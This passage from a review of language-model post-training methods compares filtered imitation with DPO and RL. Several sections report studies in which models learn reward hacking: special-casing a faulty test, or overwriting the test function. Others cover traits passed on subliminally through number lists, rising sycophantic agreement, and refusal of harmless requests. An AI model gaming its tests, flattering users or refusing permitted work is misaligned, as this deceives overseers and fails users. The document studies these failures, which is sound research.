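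Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. In a toy network, a rare pattern overlapped more with others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. If the direction for toxicity is more distinct, developers can suppress toxicity with less damage to other abilities. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity slightly better from the larger models' activations when those models had been trained on 4chan text.

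Imitation gained much less from the toxic data than DPO did. We'd expect this if contrast works better once the model has a clear representation of what to avoid. But the two methods used different general-purpose datasets, so contrast may not explain the whole difference. Strong steering damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text more when the pre-training data included 4chan.

Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training from the start worked better than ordinary pre-training followed by conditional fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning took up half of the training. This is a reason to label bad text from the start rather than leave it unlabelled and correct the model later. Both papers also suggest that deleting all examples of a behavior can make it harder to control.

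### Honest code with suspicious reasoning

A perfect filter on final answers can still leave bad habits in the training data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass them all only by writing a special case for the wrong test, which counted as a hack. With a system prompt encouraging this, it hacked 28% of the time.

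The experimenters sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only the honest ones. An automated judge checked the code, and the experimenters removed two or three hacks it had missed. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 examples, but without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than before. When they left the original prompt in the training data, hacking fell.

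The filter had checked the code but not the reasoning before it. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It discussed adding a workaround, then wrote the correct function. Imitating such examples made reasoning about workarounds more likely, as well as honest code.

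Kim and Barke's analysis of guided samples helps explain why changing the prompt mattered. In their analysis, training gives extra weight to answers that a hint made more likely. The hack-encouraging prompt probably led to more honest solutions with a lot of reasoning about tests, so those solutions had extra influence. A model that reproduced the filtered data exactly would never hack, but 146 examples are too few to determine a model's behavior that precisely.

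The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The experimenters didn't train on the code without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation directly. They also don't think this mechanism explains why leading models hack today.

### Traits hidden in numbers

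A filter that reads the whole output can also fail. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a trait through data that appear unrelated to it. In the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any output that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining outputs, without the instruction, becomes more likely to name cats as its favorite animal. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and written reasoning.

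The filter can ensure that no text about cats remains, but the instruction also changes which numbers the teacher tends to choose. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the frequencies of the numbers were enough to pass on a preference. They replaced each number with one drawn at random according to the teacher's frequencies, regardless of the rest of the list. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more in OLMo.

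Cloud and colleagues argued that the teacher and student need to share a base model. If both start from the same weights, they showed, training the student on the teacher's outputs can move its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, even when the outputs are about something else. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang and colleagues later found some, but it was much weaker. Their table counts training runs in which the student favored the target animal more than every comparison student did:

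| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base, but it is far more likely with one. This matters for RFT, which often trains a model on outputs from a closely related model.

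It is less clear how often the effect would occur in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt used in training and 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all of a Pythia model's weights, so the effect can occur without LoRA.

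Adding negative examples wouldn't automatically solve this problem, because a grader that can't detect the trait in a list of numbers can't mark the list as bad. Developers would have to test the student's behavior directly, and even those tests can miss a change in behavior. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training can increase a different trait more than the one the teacher had.

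### How filtering protects shortcuts

Suppose a model answers 1,000 users who each state a belief. In 900 cases the user is right and the model agrees. In the other 100 the user is wrong, and the model agrees 90 times and corrects the user ten times. A perfect accuracy filter removes the 90 flattering replies and keeps the other 910. The rules "always agree" and "check the facts" conflict on 10% of the original prompts, but on only ten of the 910 retained examples, or 1.1%.

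Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, a paper on training models to judge answers, prove the general version of this. Let δ be the share of all cases in which a shortcut and a sound rule disagree, and ε the share in the filtered data. Then

δ − ε = (share discarded) × (disagreement among the discarded cases − ε)

In the example, this is 0.09 × (1 − 0.011), or about 8.9 percentage points. Filtering lowers the share of disagreements whenever they are more common among low-scoring outputs than high-scoring ones. Replacing the shortcut with the sound rule then improves the imitation objective by only ε, compared with δ for reinforcement learning on all the prompts. If ε is small, a finite dataset may contain no disagreements.

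The sound rule still fits the filtered data best, so a model can learn it by imitation with enough examples. A developer could also keep sampling until every prompt has an accepted answer, which would restore the conflicting cases to 10% without negatives. The flattering replies are useful because they are already available and provide 90 examples of the shortcut failing. None of these approaches helps if the grader favours flattering replies.

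Preference pairs can introduce their own shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of a widely used preference dataset, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that never appeared in the preferred answers. A model could learn to use this marker to tell the answers apart without judging their quality. The team removed that part of the data before training.

### Discarding hacks or penalizing them

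*Steering RL Training* compares the two approaches in online training. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model solved programming problems in a setting where its code could replace the function that ran the tests. The model almost never tried this before training, but after 200 GRPO steps with no safeguard, it cheated on about 79% of held-out problems.

With a perfect detector, discarding the hacked solutions during training reduced cheating to 0.9%, while penalizing them reduced it to about zero. The remaining cheating appears to come from solutions that were correct but also replaced the tests. These didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in the training data and earned full reward, and attempts to replace the tests became more common. As with Azarbal and colleagues' filter, removing the bad outcomes did not remove all of the behavior that led to them.

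The difference was larger with imperfect detectors. Cheating rose above 20% in four runs that discarded suspected hacks and in one that penalized them. But at the same detector accuracy, discarding left programming performance about 2.3 points higher. A penalty covers the entire solution, so a false alarm discourages good code. Both approaches used GRPO and still trained against ordinary wrong answers, so the experiment tests only how to handle hacks, not whether a model can learn from good examples alone.

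Filtering can work very well if it happens before the behavior is established. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed all cheating examples from the initial fine-tuning data, then trained the model with the same reinforcement learning as before. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model continued to learn the real task. Penalties during reinforcement learning also preserved performance, and larger penalties reduced cheating on two other programming tests, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

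Better detectors also make filtering more useful. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), training with a loophole reduced a model's true accuracy on mathematics problems to 5.7%, compared with 48.4% after training on clean prompts. Filtering out suspected hacks before fine-tuning recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

### Refusing harmful requests

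Refusal is probably the best case for curated demonstrations. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier evidence that if about 5% of the fine-tuning examples are refusals of harmful requests, a model often responds safely to about 95% of such requests. The model doesn't need to see harmful answers to learn this, but it may also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

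Contrast can help to correct this. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse in Hausa, first by imitation and then with DPO. After DPO, the models still refused every harmful test prompt, and they wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones, close to the rate before any safety training. But the wording got much worse. After imitation alone, 32% or 45% of responses to harmful prompts were medium or high quality, depending on the data. After DPO, 94–95% of refusals were low quality. DPO rewards a model for making the good answer more likely relative to the bad one, which it can do without learning to write either answer well.

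A large gap doesn't guarantee that the model behaves differently, either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one, training separated the preferred and rejected answers almost perfectly, but the text the model wrote didn't change.

General preference training can also weaken refusals a model has already learned. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on ordinary chat preferences lowered refusal rates on three safety tests by an average of 9.1 points. The drop was 6.8 points when the last part of pre-training had included safety data. Razin and colleagues found that even training on pairs meant to strengthen refusals can shift probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Developers who use DPO therefore need to check the answers the model writes, including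 those to requests outside the preference data.

### Are prohibitions enough?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that negative constraints are a better basis for alignment than positive preferences. Which answer is better depends on the user, the purpose and many qualities at once. Errors and prohibited acts, in Cheng's view, are separate, checkable and finite in number. Each new prohibition removes some possible answers, until almost anything left is acceptable. Cheng draws on Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general claim that no number of supporting cases can prove.

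The paper has no new experiments, and some of its evidence is weaker than it appears. Cheng cites methods that train models only on answers people disliked, or only on text they should forget, and Zhu and colleagues' result that penalizing wrong answers can nearly match full reinforcement learning on mathematics. But Kahneman–Tversky optimization, also cited, learns from both desirable and undesirable answers. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, also trains on the revised answers. These last two examples show that negative feedback is useful, but they don't show that positive feedback is unnecessary.

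Errors are not always finite and easy to list. In Samineni and colleagues' number puzzles, a model trained on wrong answers alone solved none, because there were so many other wrong answers. Korbak and colleagues were still finding prompts that produced unwanted text after ten rounds of searching. Prohibitions can also depend on context as much as preferences do. The same chemistry explanation may be suitable for a safety course but dangerous to give to someone planning an attack.

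Training a model to make one forbidden answer less likely can make another, equally bad answer more likely, although Cheng is right that adding a prohibition never makes a forbidden answer acceptable. A model that refused every request would also satisfy most prohibitions, but it would be useless. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and proposes using negative constraints mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency.

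This narrower proposal has better support. Gold's results show that a single labelled negative example can rule out an overly broad rule that no number of positive examples would contradict, and penalties removed the remaining cheating in *Steering RL Training*. But a label on one bad answer doesn't identify what was wrong with it. If a reply is long, polite and flattering, the model could learn to avoid any of those qualities. Adding a non-flattering reply of similar length and tone would make it much clearer that flattery was the problem, and would also give the model a good answer to imitate.

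## What developers of released models do

Developers of released models have a lot of money at stake when they choose between imitation and contrast, and some publish their recipes. These recipes are observational evidence, because developers rarely train the same model with and without a given stage. But the recipes cover much larger models than most controlled experiments do.

Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 (2023) with several rounds of rejection sampling, followed by PPO. For Llama 3 (2024), it fine-tuned on rejection-sampled answers, applied DPO, and repeated the two steps several times.

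### Using RL to write training data

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 (2025), an open-weight reasoning model, by alternating between RL and filtered imitation. It had first trained a version with RL alone, which reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), starting with some supervised fine-tuning fixed these problems and improved performance. DeepSeek then ran a round of RL, sampled from the resulting model, and kept about 600,000 correct, readable answers. It added about 200,000 other kinds of examples, fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set, and ran RL again. It also fine-tuned several smaller models on the same data, without RL.

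*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a Tencent model for robots and other physical agents, describes a similar plan in more detail. The first supervised stage includes only a few tens of thousands of examples with written reasoning, enough to teach the format. GRPO then improves the model's reasoning, and the improved model writes four answers to each question in a large pool. An answer enters the training set only if it passes the grader used in RL and another model judges its reasoning coherent and consistent with the image. The filter also favors questions on which the surviving answers agree. Checking the reasoning should remove some flawed steps of the kind Setlur and colleagues found in solutions with correct answers.

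This produced about a million examples. The developers went back to the pre-trained model and fine-tuned it on these examples, because continuing from the RL-trained model would have carried over its narrow range of outputs. They then trained two copies of the result with more RL, one on tasks with graded scores, such as pointing to an object, which reward short and precise answers, and the other on right-or-wrong tasks, which tend to benefit from longer reasoning. They merged the parameters of both copies to make the released model.

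For navigation, the supervised data also cover the model's own mistakes. A partly trained model chooses some moves, and a planner that knows the shortest route supplies the right move from every position reached, including those after a wrong turn. The model imitates only the planner's moves, so it learns to recover from errors without any negative gradient.

The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for a small model of the previous generation. But the developers also changed the architecture and the data, so the improvement can't be credited to the training sequence.

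### What each stage added to Olmo 3

Much better evidence comes from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, who released the data and intermediate versions of their models and compared some of the stages. Their reasoning models go through three:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning mostly written by other models. Automatic checks remove incorrect answers in some subjects, including part of the programming data.
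2. DPO on 200,000 pairs built by the delta learning method of Geng and colleagues. The preferred answers come from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B.
3. A variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts.

In one comparison, they took a 7B model that had finished the first stage and continued in two ways, using the same preferred answers. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks:

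| Further training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Imitation lowered the score on all ten benchmarks, while DPO raised seven and lowered three. The drop from imitation is surprising because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its answers were weaker than those the trained model had already learned from. They filtered the answers for topic and for mentions of other developers' models but don't describe checking them for correctness. The comparison shows that imitating a stronger model can stop working, but it doesn't test imitating verified answers or the trained model's own best ones.

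A second comparison left out DPO, RL or both:

| Stages | Average | Instruction following (IFEval) | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.1 | 77.9 | 57.6 |
| Supervised, DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 62.7 |
| Supervised, RL | 71.9 | 82.8 | 62.4 |
| Supervised, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 82.3 | 64.2 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points, RL alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, so neither stage made the other redundant. RL was much better for instruction following, which DPO made slightly worse. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the supervised model when each had up to 32 attempts, so DPO did more than make the model consistent. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

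Both added stages use bad answers, but they also include new prompts and more training, and RL adds fresh samples. A run that kept imitating the model's own fresh correct answers would have helped separate these effects, as the controlled comparisons of GRPO and RFT are meant to do.

The later stages also lowered some scores. In the 32B version that answers without extended reasoning, the AIME 2024 score rose from 12.7 after supervised training to 35.2 after DPO and 67.8 after RL, but the safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 after DPO and barely recovered. The AlpacaEval 2 chat score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO, then fell to 59.8 with RL.

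Another side effect was that Olmo 3 7B agreed with users' views more often. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RL. The rate was higher when the DPO data contained only delta learning pairs than when it contained only pairs graded by a GPT model. This may be because the larger Qwen model agreed with users more often than the smaller one, so the pairs rewarded agreement along with better answers.

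### The order of stages in 2026

The order of training stages varies across six reports from 2026: *Solar Open Technical Report*, *GLM-5*, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, *DeepSeek-V4*, *Muse Glimmer 30B* and *K2-Horizon*. In such reports, "supervised fine-tuning" is broader than filtered imitation because it can include human-written and unfiltered examples.

| Report | Supervised fine-tuning | What follows it |
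|---|---|---|
| *Solar Open Technical Report* | On successful solutions, some from preliminary RL runs | RL |
| *GLM-5* | At the start | RL for reasoning, general RL, on-policy distillation |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | At the start, in two steps | RL with verifiers, repeated on-policy distillation |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | At the start, separately for each subject | GRPO for each subject, on-policy distillation into one model |
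| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | At the start, about one pass over each dataset | On-policy distillation, RL |
| *K2-Horizon*, three of six sizes | After RL | Nothing |

Supervised training usually comes first, partly because RL needs some successes to work with. In *EmbodyAgent* (2026), a research project on robot control, the 9-billion-parameter base model failed all 100 test cases because every attempt ended in badly formatted output. RL on that model would have had no successes to reinforce. Imitating 1,475 examples from a stronger model fixed the format but raised the number of successes only to 14, and 64 rounds of RL then raised it to 84. The project didn't test whether 64 rounds of filtered imitation would have come close to 84.

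A supervised stage can also leave too little variety in a model's outputs for RL. The developers of Muse Glimmer limited repetition in their supervised data to keep the model's entropy from falling. This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that learning slows when a model writes nearly the same solution every time.

### Distillation as a way to combine gains

DeepSeek-R1 used filtered samples to carry what RL had learned into a fresh model. Several of the 2026 recipes use *on-policy distillation* for a similar purpose. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each position. In the simplest version, the advantage of a token is

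A = log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gave it 20%, the advantage is −1.10 and training makes the token less likely. If the numbers are reversed, the advantage is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. The method therefore has a negative gradient even though nobody graded the answer as bad. It can also correct one token in an otherwise good answer, which a grade for the whole answer can't do.

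DeepSeek's developers consider this version too noisy and often unstable, so for DeepSeek-V4 they compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position. They first trained more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, each with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. They then distilled the specialists into one model, instead of using RL on a mixture of tasks as they had for DeepSeek-V3.2. They report that distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed RL or with merging the specialists' parameters.

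GLM-5's developers used distillation to restore skills from earlier stages that had eroded as RL trained the model for one goal after another. The final model from each earlier stage served as a teacher. They needed only one answer per prompt, because the teacher supplies the comparison. Ordinary GRPO compares answers within a group, so a group of one would always have an advantage of zero.

NVIDIA made a similar change within a few months. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three RL stages in a row, for tasks with verifiers, software engineering and human preferences. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the company added repeated distillation from several specialized teachers.

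Filtered imitation is still common for passing abilities to smaller models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes several open projects, including OpenThinker and Open-R1, that fine-tune a student on a teacher's solutions without an online RL stage. The datasets range from about 10,000 examples to more than a million, and the filters include comparing final answers and running test programs. When the teacher is a model like DeepSeek-R1, its own training used bad outputs, even though the student isn't trained on any.

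### How general the pattern is

In most of these recipes, developers train a model to imitate selected outputs, either to give it a starting point or to transfer gains from another model. For further improvement, they use a method that can also make outputs less likely. The order is similar in image generation. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviewed ten technical reports published between April 2025 and April 2026 and found that every system went through supervised fine-tuning and then RL, usually combining DPO and GRPO.

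K2-Horizon is the clearest exception. Its 375B, 7B and 3.7B models had supervised training after RL, on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Two other sizes had supervised training and no RL. For part of this training, the developers used all the solutions without checking whether they were correct. Imitation can make sense as a last step if another developer's model is better than anything RL has produced so far. The lack of a filter is less surprising given evidence from Yu and colleagues that imitating incorrect solutions can work almost as well as imitating correct ones.

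### Cost, habit and missing comparisons

RL is expensive, and experimenting with it is even more so. For the 32B reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to generate answers and eight to train on them. They write that they could not test all the options because RL experiments took too long and cost too much. They also reused the 7B model's data mixture because they lacked time and computing power.

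Developers also learn from each other's reports. Tencent's team cites DeepSeek-R1 as the model for its filtered fine-tuning, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* advises new laboratories to execute the standard recipe well instead of looking for their own. Ten matching recipes may therefore be much weaker evidence than ten independent tests. Developers have little reason to describe the recipes they abandoned, so the reports could hardly mention a stage that many of them tried and dropped.

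Even when scores are reported after each stage, a later stage's gain may not come from its training method alone, because that stage starts from a better model and often gets different data and far more computation. The fairest test would compare filtered imitation with a method that uses negatives, giving both the same starting model, prompts and amount of computation, but none of the stage comparisons here does that.

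The developers of the strongest closed models publish little about how they train them. When DeepSeek released V4, it estimated that the model was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. The open recipes may resemble the closed ones, but outsiders can't check.
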